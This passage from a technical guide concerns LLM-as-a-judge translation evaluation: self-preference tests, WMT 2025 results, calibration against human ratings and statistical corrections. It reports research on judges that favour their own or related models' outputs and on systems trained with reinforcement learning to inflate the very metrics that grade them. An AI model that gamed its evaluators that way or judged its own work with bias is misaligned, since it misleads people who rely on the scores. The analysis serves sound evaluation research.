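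Reporting scores by length band requires no model. To compare systems A and B, the user can separate the segments where A's translation is longer from those where B's is longer. Suppose A leads by 3 points in the first band, which holds 1,600 of 2,000 segments, and trails by 1 point in the second. A then leads by 2.2 points on the plain average, but by only 1 point if the bands are weighted equally. Grouping segments by source length also shows whether a system's lead comes only from short segments.

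The smaller band has 400 segments, so its average has twice the standard error of the larger band's, and weighting the two equally gives that noise more influence. In the AlpacaEval study, averaging over two such bands brought the correlation with Chatbot Arena to 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the regression. In the same study, truncating the bad answers raised the win rate by 40.8 points.

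## Testing for self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own translations higher than other translations of the same quality. A test for self-preference has to compare equally good translations, since GPT-4 may otherwise score its own higher simply because they are better.

The original GEMBA experiment couldn't detect self-preference. Kocmi and Federmann used translations from WMT 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so GPT-4 never scored its own translations. Today the best models for translating and for scoring translations are often the same or closely related.

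### Comparing texts with the same human rating

The test needs a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge, usually human ratings. The tester groups the texts by human rating and, within each group, compares the judge's average score for its own texts with its average score for everyone else's:

$$\text{self-preference} = \sum_h w_h \left(\bar{J}_{\text{own},h} - \bar{J}_{\text{other},h}\right)$$

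Here h is a human rating, J̄ is the judge's average score for texts with that rating, and w is the share of the judge's own texts that received that rating. In this invented example, GPT-4 scores 100 of its own translations and 100 by another system.

| Human rating | GPT-4's texts | Average score | Other texts | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 95 | 30 | 94 | +1 |
| 80 | 30 | 90 | 40 | 87 | +3 |
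| 40 | 10 | 75 | 30 | 70 | +5 |
| All | 100 | 91.5 | 100 | 84.0 | +7.5 |

GPT-4 scores its own translations 7.5 points higher on average than other translations, but human raters also rate them higher. When the human ratings are equal, the average gap is 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 3 + 0.1 · 5 = 2 points. The other 5.5 points come from the difference in quality.

Even the remaining 2 points may not all be bias, because human ratings are noisy. Some texts rated 80 deserve a 90 and others a 70. If GPT-4's translations are mostly good, its texts rated 80 will include more of the underrated ones, so they deserve slightly higher scores than the other system's texts rated 80. Averaging several human ratings per text reduces this problem. An unrelated judge can also score the same texts as a check. If that judge shows a gap of 1.5 points at equal human ratings, only 0.5 points are specific to GPT-4.

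### Why a judge might favour its own text

In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. They considered the data too limited to call this a bias.

One possible cause of self-preference is that a model recognises its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare their own summaries with summaries by other models and by people. They also fine-tuned models to be better or worse at identifying their own summaries. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship.

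Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference comes from familiarity rather than self-recognition. A text has low *perplexity* for a model if the model can easily predict its wording. They found that LLM judges scored low-perplexity text higher than people did, even when another model had written it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for it, so the model would favour that text even without recognising it. If this is right, hiding the author's name won't remove the bias, and a judge may also favour related models that write similarly.

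A model acting as a judge can also miss an error for the same reason it made the error as a translator. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) give an example in their Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of 3,456 texts that most leading models translate badly. When translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all used a feminine word for the nurses, although the men's record shows that they are men. A judge that overlooks this clue will not mark the feminine word as an error.

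### Is the judge's own text simply better?

Several researchers argue that much of the reported self-preference has other causes. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) summarise two such arguments in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that stronger models prefer their own output more, largely because it is better. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to the judges' difficulty in assessing answers to hard questions.

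Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* that a model that picks its own summary in Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's comparisons may just be picking the better one. But fine-tuning a model to recognise its own summaries increased its preference for them without improving the summaries, so quality alone doesn't easily explain the increase.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) used a statistical model to compare a judge's scores for its own texts with its scores for others' texts, controlling for quality as measured by human ratings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own texts, and both also favoured texts by other models from their own families.

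#### Two tests without human ratings

Koyama and colleagues used 12 vision-language models to caption 4,500 pictures and then to score all the captions, with and without human captions for reference. They put each judge's scores on a common scale to remove differences in strictness, then standardised the 12 scores for each caption writer to remove differences in quality. The resulting values measured how highly each judge rated a writer relative to the other judges. By this measure, all 12 models favoured their own captions, with and without references.

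InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-preference score, 3.02, which means it rated its own captions about three standard deviations above the judges' average rating of them. The score doesn't show how large this gap is in points, because standardising can turn a small difference into a large score if the judges otherwise agree.

Chae and colleagues reached a different conclusion using material without any writing style. Ten models each picked 20 ready-made story elements from a list of 200 and did this 30 times. The same models scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but almost every other judge also ranked its selections among the best.

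To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted the following model:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{own} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{selection}}$$

The variable "own" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. The u terms account for the judge's strictness, the general quality of the selecting model's choices and the quality of the particular selection, so β_S measures the remaining self-preference. With all ten judges included, β_S was 0.181 points. It fell to 0.003 when Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly all selections one of two adjacent scores, were excluded.

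Individual judges can still show self-preference when the average effect is near zero. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, the average was again not significant, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation between 0.41 and 0.63 points. Their test also can't detect a preference for familiar wording, because people wrote all the story elements beforehand. Koyama and colleagues used captions in each model's own wording, which may be why they found self-preference in every model.

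Soumik also found that the effect differs between models. His first 50 pairs each contained one answer by Gemini and one by Claude, so he could test self-preference only in judges from those two families. He added 100 pairs in a round-robin design that covered all five judges. The judges didn't consistently prefer answers from their own family. However, the answers may have differed in accuracy or completeness, so even this design can't fully separate bias from good judgment.

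#### Evidence from translation

The Last Translation Benchmark provides a more direct test, because people rated translations by some of the models that also served as judges. People rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations highest among the machine systems in that comparison, at 77.0 out of 100. For each of four other models, the table shows how far its translations scored above or below Gemini's when rated by that model itself, by four other judges and by people. The table leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro's own judgments.

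| Translator | Its own judgment | Average of four other judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +4.8 | −5.2 | −24.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | +4.4 | +0.5 | −13.3 |
| Gemma 4 | +1.5 | −4.3 | −19.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | −1.8 | −2.6 | −15.9 |

Three of the four models scored their own translations above Gemini's, although people rated those translations much lower than Gemini's, so better quality can't explain the models' preference. The gaps in the human and model scores aren't directly comparable in size, because people and model judges use the scale differently and people rated only a sample of 317 texts. The texts were also chosen to be hard for machines, which makes shared blind spots more likely than in ordinary translation.

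Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its own translations its highest average score, and people agreed that they were the best machine translations. But it overrated them relative to the human translations, scoring its own 95.4 and the human ones 90.8, while people scored them 77.0 and 81.4.

Zouhar and colleagues measured self-preference differently. For each text, they took a model's average rank according to the other judges, subtracted its rank according to itself, and divided by the number of systems. The average ranged from 27.6% for Gemma 4, or about eight places in a field of 29, to −8.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This measure needs no human ratings, but it assumes the other judges are correct, so a judge that disagrees with them for good reason can appear biased. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also hard to reconcile with the average scores. Its negative value means that it ranked itself lower than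 the other judges did, but by average score it ranked itself first and the other judges placed it between second and tenth.

### Labels that name the author

Telling a judge who wrote a text can change the score it gives, even if the text stays the same. Chae and colleagues took pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without knowing who wrote them. They labelled each selection once as the judge's own and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

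| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The authorship label shifted the average score by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, while the actual source made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 reliably did only the raising, and GPT-5.5 reliably did only the lowering.

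The researchers repeated the test with full-length research proposals. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.1.

GEMBA's prompts don't name the translator, so a user only has to avoid naming it by accident, for example by leaving a system's name in a file header. The risk is greater when a user asks a model to translate a text and then score the result in the same conversation, because the earlier turns show that the translation is the model's own.

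### GPT-4.1 and Command A at WMT 2025

WMT 2025 offers a natural test of self-preference because GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A served as both judges and translators. CommandA-WMT, a version of Command A tuned for the competition, also took part as a translator. Kocmi and colleagues ran GEMBA-ESA, in which the judge marks errors before scoring, once with each judge. They combined these two metrics with three others, all equally weighted, into a preliminary ranking called AutoRank. They used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, usually about 18 per language pair, and as the official result for the rest.

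*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists the human scores next to the AutoRank scores. The table below counts the language pairs in which each system ranked higher, about the same or lower in AutoRank compared with the human ranking. It includes only machine systems that people rated and omits Bhojpuri and Maasai, for which AutoRank used no judges.

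| System | Better in AutoRank | Within half a place | Worse in AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Command A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| CommandA-WMT | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 13 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 and Command A gained nothing overall from having their own models among the judges. CommandA-WMT did gain. For English–Russian, it ranked second in AutoRank and eighth with people. Both judges scored it below GPT-4.1, as people did, while all three trained metrics scored it above GPT-4.1. Its gain therefore seems more likely to come from its developers' methods than from Command A scoring a related model too highly. They used preference tuning and a method that generates several translations and keeps the one most similar to the others, usually as measured by a metric.

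#### The judges' separate scores

AutoRank positions can't isolate self-preference, because three of the five metrics aren't language-model judges and an inflated score for one system pushes the others down. The judges' separate scores allow a better test. For each language, the table below compares GPT-4.1 with the machine system whose human score was closest to GPT-4.1's. A positive number means the judge scored GPT-4.1 higher.

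| English into | Closest system | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | Mistral Medium | +5.3 | +5.8 |
| Estonian | Wenyiil | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Icelandic | Erlendur | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Italian | Shy-hunyuan-MT | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Japanese | Wenyiil | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Korean | Claude 4 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Russian | Claude 4 | +4.2 | +2.6 |
| Serbian | Shy-hunyuan-MT | +0.1 | −2.2 |
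| Average | | +1.9 | +1.5 |

GPT-4.1 gave its own translations an average of 1.9 points more than translations that people rated about equally. Command A also gave GPT-4.1's translations 1.5 points more, so only 0.4 points are specific to GPT-4.1 as a judge and could be self-preference. Without the two comparisons with Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers trained it on GEMBA scores, the average is 2.3 points for both judges.

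GPT-4.1 also scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations above its own in all these languages and in Egyptian Arabic. Command A scored GPT-4.1's translations above Gemini's in three of the nine languages, so it was more favourable to GPT-4.1 than GPT-4.1 itself was.

Command A has a closely matched system for comparison only in Czech, Italian and Korean. It scored its own translations 0.4 points below those of the closest system, while GPT-4.1 scored them 1.2 points below. The difference, 0.9 points when calculated from unrounded scores, could be a slight self-preference, but three comparisons are too few to establish it.

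This test would not detect a preference that both judges share. Both may give higher scores to a style of translation that GPT-4.1 uses, which would explain why both rated GPT-4.1's translations higher than people did. People also rated only half of the source texts, those with the most varied translations, while the judges scored all of them. The results make a large self-preference in GPT-4.1 unlikely on this task, but they can't rule out one of a point or less.

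### Systems built with the metric that grades them

The largest distortion at WMT 2025 came from training a system to raise metric scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked first in AutoRank in all 14 language pairs that had both human ratings and GEMBA judges, but human raters placed it first only in English–Korean. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to raise two scores, XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. AutoRank used a smaller version of XCOMET and two other GEMBA judges.

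Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system, the best of the small open ones in ten language pairs, but its AutoRank lead was misleading. In all nine sets of separate scores, XCOMET and MetricX ranked it above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4.1 ranked it below. Human raters also ranked it below in every set except Korean. Training on GEMBA scores from DeepSeek V3 evidently did less to raise the system's scores from GPT-4.1 than training on XCOMET-XXL did to raise its scores from the trained metrics.

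GPT-4.1 wasn't immune, however. For English–Japanese it gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 89.6 points and Mistral Medium 86.2, while people gave them 79.9 and 84.8.

Picking the translation that a judge scores highest can also inflate that judge's scores, even without any training. Suppose a system produces ten equally good translations of a sentence, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the selected translation scores about 7.7 points too high. A second judge's scores have no such inflation if its errors are independent of the first judge's. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 3.8 points of the inflation remain.

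In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal and colleagues (2025) call this problem *metric interference*. They studied systems whose developers had used a metric to filter training data or to choose among translations. The interference distorted scores even when the evaluation used a different but related metric, so switching from one version of COMET to another is not enough to avoid it.

The effect also influences how metrics are evaluated. In the WMT 2025 data that Lavie and colleagues analysed, language-model judges outperformed trained metrics partly because few developers had optimised for the judges.

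Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe a system that generates a pool of translations and has language models compare them in pairs to choose the best. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a Cohere translation model whose developers relied on language-model judges throughout, with a modified GEMBA-ESA prompt that scores fluency and adequacy separately. They first checked the judges against human annotations of 24,000 segments in ten languages.

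Both are reasonable ways to build a translator, and selection by a good judge can improve the result. But a score from the same judge can't measure the size of the improvement, because it also reflects the judge's own errors. Developers who report GEMBA scores should state which judges they used for filtering, training and selection.

### Choosing judges and checking them

The easiest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the systems under test. A system's family isn't always obvious from its name. At WMT 2025, seven submissions, including Algharb and Wenyiil, used a Qwen model as their base, so a Qwen judge would have scored many systems from its own family. Koyama and colleagues found that some related models favoured one another, perhaps because they shared components and training data.

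When a test compares many systems, there may be no judge that is unrelated to all of them. Averaging the scores of judges from several model families reduces the bias. If one of four judges adds 2 points to its own translations, their average score rises by only 0.5. Koyama and colleagues selected judges and combined their scores using fitted weights, which reduced the bias without reducing agreement with human raters.

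Leaving out each judge's scores for its own family removes the bias completely, but it creates a new problem if some judges are stricter than others. For English–Estonian at WMT 2025, the two judges gave these scores:

| System | Command A | GPT-4.1 | Average | Average without self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.1 | 90.7 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 87.9 | 81.6 | 75.2 |

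When its score for itself is left out, GPT-4.1 falls more than seven points behind Gemini, even though Command A, the only judge left to score it, preferred it to Gemini. This happens because Command A scored both systems lower than GPT-4.1 did, and only Gemini's average still includes a score from GPT-4.1. Putting the judges on a common scale before leaving out any scores fixes this. The simplest way is to take a set of systems that all the judges are allowed to score, and subtract each judge's average for that set from all of that judge's scores.

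More specific instructions can also reduce self-preference. Each text in the Last Translation Benchmark comes with human-written rules, such as a warning that the Czech translation must not imply that the nurses are women. When judges only had to check whether translations followed these rules, the self-preference that Zouhar and colleagues measured fell from 27.6% to 8.9% for Gemma 4 and from 14.7% to 8.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini. However, someone has to write the rules. When models wrote their own before translating, their translations improved only slightly because they rarely identified what made the text difficult.

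Human checks are most useful where judges disagree. At WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used each of the five metrics to sort the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten equal groups by score. For about 6% of the translations, two metrics' placements were at least eight groups apart. A sample of those translations is a good place to start. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* used a broader check, comparing language models' labels with the author's own for 500 translations.

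Disagreement between judges won't reveal errors that they all make. For English–Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, Command A and GPT-4.1 gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 76.3 and 75.0 points, while human raters gave it 3.2. The human check therefore also needs a random sample, including translations on which the judges agree.

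## Checking a judge against human ratings and reporting the result

Published agreement figures come from other people's texts, languages and raters, so anyone who relies on a judge has to measure its agreement on their own material. For translation, the work has four steps:

1. Choose source segments at random, with enough easy and hard ones, and collect every system's translation of each chosen segment.
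2. Have at least two people who know both languages rate every translation. They work separately and see neither the system's name nor the judge's score.
3. Measure how far the raters agree with each other.
4. Compare the judge with the raters.

The order matters because the judge is assessed against the level of agreement between humans. If two people disagree widely and the judge disagrees with both, the judge may be wrong or the task may be unclear, and there is no way to tell which from the ratings alone. Anyone who tries several prompts also needs a new sample for the final comparison, because the prompt that fits one sample best does so partly by chance.

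Rating the same source segments for all systems gives a more precise comparison from the same number of ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. When the two systems being compared were rated on different segments, the variance of the estimated difference between them was 16% to 181% higher on average, depending on the dataset. With a 181% increase, it takes almost three times as many ratings to reach the same precision as with shared segments.

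### Krippendorff's alpha and replacing one rater

*Krippendorff's alpha* measures how far raters agree on the scores themselves, not just on the order:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores on a numerical scale, D_o is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same translation. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool, regardless of translation. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives about 0. A negative value means the raters disagree systematically.

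Here are invented scores for four translations:

| Translation | Rater A | Rater B | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

The two people differ by ten points on three translations, so D_o is 300/4 = 75. D_e is about 968, and α is 0.92.

In the *leave-one-out comparison*, the judge replaces each rater in turn. α is 0.47 when the judge replaces A and 0.62 when it replaces B, an average of 0.54. An ordinary correlation would not show this drop, since the judge's scores correlate at 0.99 with A's and 0.95 with B's, and the two people's scores correlate at 0.95 with each other. The judge's scores are too high, which does little harm when it ranks systems but a lot when someone accepts every translation above 85. It makes sense to report α alongside a measure of ranking.

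Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) made this comparison for four judges in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. Federmann is one of GEMBA's two creators, and the team did the study at Apple. They used 44 combinations of language pair and text type from the WMT 2025 ratings. Replacing a person with Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly raised agreement in 8 combinations and significantly lowered it in 20. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreement was significantly higher in 3 and significantly lower in 32.

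Researchers often treat an α of 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the human raters in the WMT data fell short of it, and Almaghout and her co-authors doubt that the threshold is realistic for such a subjective task. α also depends on how much the translations differ in quality, so the threshold shouldn't be applied mechanically. In the example, the same two people get an α of exactly 0 on translations 1 and 2 alone. Their scores are no further apart than before, but these translations are so similar in quality that a ten-point difference lowers α much more.

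The opposite happened with Egyptian Arabic, where α between people exceeded 0.90 for every type of text. People gave a zero to the roughly 60% of translations that were in Modern Standard Arabic, which left a huge gap between their scores and the rest. The judges gave these translations high scores, even though the prompt named the dialect and told them to give zero for the wrong language or variety, and their α with people was negative.

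A judge can also agree with people better than people agree with each other because the human ratings are unreliable. In Apple's own test set, three of the four judges did significantly better on this comparison for translations between two languages other than English, where human agreement was especially low. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, the α between two rounds of human annotation was negative or close to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed far better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using such differences in agreement to find faulty annotation. A third rater should then decide which round is at fault, since the judge may agree with the worse one.

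### Resampling by source segment

An α from 100 segments is an estimate, and *bootstrap resampling* shows how much it could vary. A program draws 100 segments at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the translations and ratings for each drawn segment, recalculates α, and repeats the process thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

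The program has to draw whole source segments instead of single ratings, because a sentence's difficulty affects the scores of all its translations. Thirteen systems and 200 segments give 2,600 translations. If scores for the same segment correlate at 0.3, the average of all 2,600 is only as precise as the average of about 565 independent scores. Resampling single ratings would ignore this correlation and make the interval too narrow.

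Almaghout and colleagues drew 10,000 such samples and calculated both human–human and judge–human agreement on each one, which let them compute a confidence interval for the difference. They corrected for the number of comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at 5%.

The paper notes that its test can't establish that a judge and a person are equivalent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not differ significantly from a person in 16 of the 44 combinations, but a small sample could produce that result even for a much worse judge. Claiming that a judge is about as good as a person requires setting a margin in advance, such as 0.05, and showing that the whole interval for the judge's shortfall lies within it.

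### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Human ratings can do more than approve or reject a judge. If the judge scores the whole test set and people rate a random part of it, the ratings show how far off the judge's scores are on average, and the user can correct for it:

$$\text{corrected mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{rated}} (H_i - J_i)$$

J is the judge's score, H is the average human rating, N is the number of segments in the test set, and n is the number that people rated. In this invented example, for each of two systems, the judge scores 2,000 segments and people rate 200 of them.

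| | System A | System B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean, 2,000 segments | 91.0 | 89.0 | −2.0 |
| Human minus judge, 200 segments | −6.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Corrected mean | 85.0 | 87.0 | +2.0 |
| Standard deviation of human minus judge | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 95% confidence interval | 83.4 to 86.6 | 85.4 to 88.6 | 0.2 to 3.8 |

The judge's mean covers every segment in the test set, so the uncertainty comes only from the correction. With s as the standard deviation in the fourth row, the interval is

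$$\text{corrected mean} \pm 1.96 \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}$$

For system A, this is 1.96 · 0.849 · 0.949, or about 1.6 points. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 20, the 200 human ratings alone would give an interval of ±2.6. These intervals describe this test set. For new texts of the same kind, the interval for A grows to about ±1.8 because the choice of the 2,000 segments adds some uncertainty.

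The calculation assumes that the rated segments are a random sample of the segments the judge scored. Suppose a fifth of the test set is hard, but half of the rated segments come from the hard part. If the correction is −12 on hard segments and −3 on easy ones, the unweighted average is −7.5. Weighting the two parts by their share of the test set gives the right value, 0.2 · (−12) + 0.8 · (−3) = −4.8. If someone picked translations because two judges disagreed about them, the correction can't use those translations without such weights.

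Each system also needs its own correction. In the example, the judge overrates A by six points and B by two. A shared correction of −4 would put A at 87 and B at 85, leaving A two points ahead, as in the judge's raw scores. Subtracting the same number from every system's score doesn't change the ranking, so the human ratings would not affect the comparison.

### How much annotation a judge saves

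The corrected mean is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Gao and colleagues apply it to the difference between two translation systems. They multiply the judge's scores by a factor λ, estimated from the rated segments. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the result is essentially the corrected mean above. The factor also allows the judge and the raters to use different scales, so scores of one to five stars can be combined with human ratings from 0 to 100.

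The method was tested on WMT datasets, with the complete human ratings of each dataset treated as the truth. Each trial drew 20 to 200 segments with human scores and 800 without. The 95% intervals based on GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

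The share of human ratings a judge saves depends on how closely its score differences between two systems correlate with the human score differences across segments. If this correlation is r, the judge saves about r² of the human ratings, provided that it scores far more segments than people do. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the ratings, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*. At a ratio of 0.4, 120 human-rated segments with the judge are about as informative as 200 without it.

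MetricX narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU did. The ratio generally ranked metrics very differently from measures such as soft pairwise accuracy, and more like measures for single segments did. This matters for GEMBA because a judge that ranks systems well but gives half of all segments a 95 may be a good choice on its own and still save few human ratings. The ratio doesn't measure agreement, because it squares the correlation. A metric that consistently gave bad translations high scores could also save ratings.

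The method is less dependable with very few ratings. In simulations with small samples, the standard significance test could indicate a difference between equally good systems too often. A permutation test, which swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments and counts how often a gap that large appears by chance, was more reliable but less likely to detect a real difference. The framework also doesn't account for disagreement between raters, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would change with different raters.

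### Accept-or-reject judgments

Some users only want to know what share of the translations is acceptable. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why the share that a judge accepts is usually wrong, and correct it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here p is the share of translations that the judge accepts, q₁ is the share of good translations that it accepts, and q₀ is the share of bad ones that it rejects. Human labels on a calibration sample give q₁ and q₀. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good translations and rejects 70% of bad ones. If half of the translations are good, it accepts 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 60%, and the formula recovers the true share, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. Without the correction, this judge overestimates the share of good translations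 when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%.

A confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in q₁ and q₀ as well as in p. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with these error rates accepts 30% of the texts, and about 200 calibration items are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The corrected share in that example is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off, which makes it narrower. By the same variance formula, an interval that narrow around a corrected share of 50% needs about 640 calibration items, half good and half bad.

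Unlike the corrected mean, the formula stays valid if the test set contains a different share of good translations than the calibration sample, provided that q₁ and q₀ stay the same. Values measured once can therefore be reused for every system only if q₁ and q₀ do not differ between systems.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can produce large errors. The formula's denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good output from bad. Dividing by a J below 1 enlarges any error. If two systems are equally good but the judge accepts one system's output 5 percentage points more often, correcting both with the same J of 0.2 turns that gap into 25 percentage points.

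In Fiedler's test, two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives J for each combination of judge and model.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
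| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, so a relationship between the judge and the model it marks can't be the whole cause. One comparison using a shared correction produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and checking that the difference is small before sharing a correction, although this check uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

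### The GPT-4 versions behind the 2023 figures

In the GEMBA-MQM paper, Kocmi and Federmann warned against using their own metric on GPT models to demonstrate improvements in academic work. They reasoned that nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contains, so it could include any published test set, and that OpenAI may change or withdraw the model.

The last of these has happened. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* notices and from Microsoft, whose Azure service Kocmi and Federmann used to access the models. A dash means Microsoft's list of retired models has no entry.

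| Model | End at OpenAI | End on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, Babbage, Curie, Davinci-002, Davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 | 14 June 2024 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 26 March 2026 | 6 June 2025 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 23 October 2026 | 6 June 2025 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 23 October 2026 | – |
| GPT-4o (August and November 2024), GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 14 January 2027 | – |

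By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had removed both original GPT-4 versions from its list of upcoming shutdowns, so only the models in the last row are still available through the standard interface. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but other researchers can't count on that.

The original paper identifies the model only as "gpt-4". It was probably the March version, because OpenAI didn't announce the next one until 13 June 2023. Either way, nobody can now rerun the GEMBA prompts on that model to check whether it again puts 89.8% of system pairs in the right order. GPT-2 is the only one of the nine models in the experiment with downloadable weights, and it never produced a usable score.

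Kocmi and Federmann released their code, prompts and all the scores, so others can still recalculate the accuracies or apply newer measures to the same scores. But they can't score a new translation with the same judge, and a score from another model isn't comparable without a new calibration.

Users of GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, the model behind GEMBA V2, can still find out how the old and new judges' scales differ on their own texts by scoring the same few hundred segments with both before 14 January 2027.

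The settings may not carry over either. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or return token probabilities. That rules out the temperature of zero used in the original GEMBA procedure and direct probability weighting. The only way to measure how much the scores vary is then to repeat a sample of the judgments. A name such as "chat-latest" doesn't identify a fixed version, since OpenAI pointed it to a new model in June, August and October 2026.

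### Test sets that judges may have seen

GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the WMT 2022 ratings, given when they were released, but a judge trained since then may have. High agreement with those ratings is therefore weaker evidence that a newer model judges well than it was for GPT-4.

Almaghout and colleagues have the same concern about the WMT 2023 ratings, which appeared before their four judges finished training. They consider the WMT 2025 ratings probably safe. Apple's own test set, which covers 70 language pairs, has never been public, so no judge can have trained on it. But licensing prevents the team from releasing it, so nobody else can repeat that part of the study. New human ratings of one's own texts avoid the problem if they stay private until the judge has scored the texts.

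### The case for open-weight judges

In 2023, Kocmi and Federmann recommended open models, such as Llama 2, because their weights are fixed. Microsoft stopped hosting Llama 2 on 30 June 2025, but researchers who have the weights can still run it on other machines. Keeping a fixed copy also rules out unannounced changes to the model, which Junczys-Dowmunt suspected when GPT-4o's results collapsed in 2025.

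Contamination remains possible with open-weight models, because most of their developers don't publish the training data. The software, numerical precision and sampling settings can also change a score, so a report has to record them along with the weights. Open-weight models may also be worse judges. In the Apple study, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people better than the three open-weight judges did for most language pairs.

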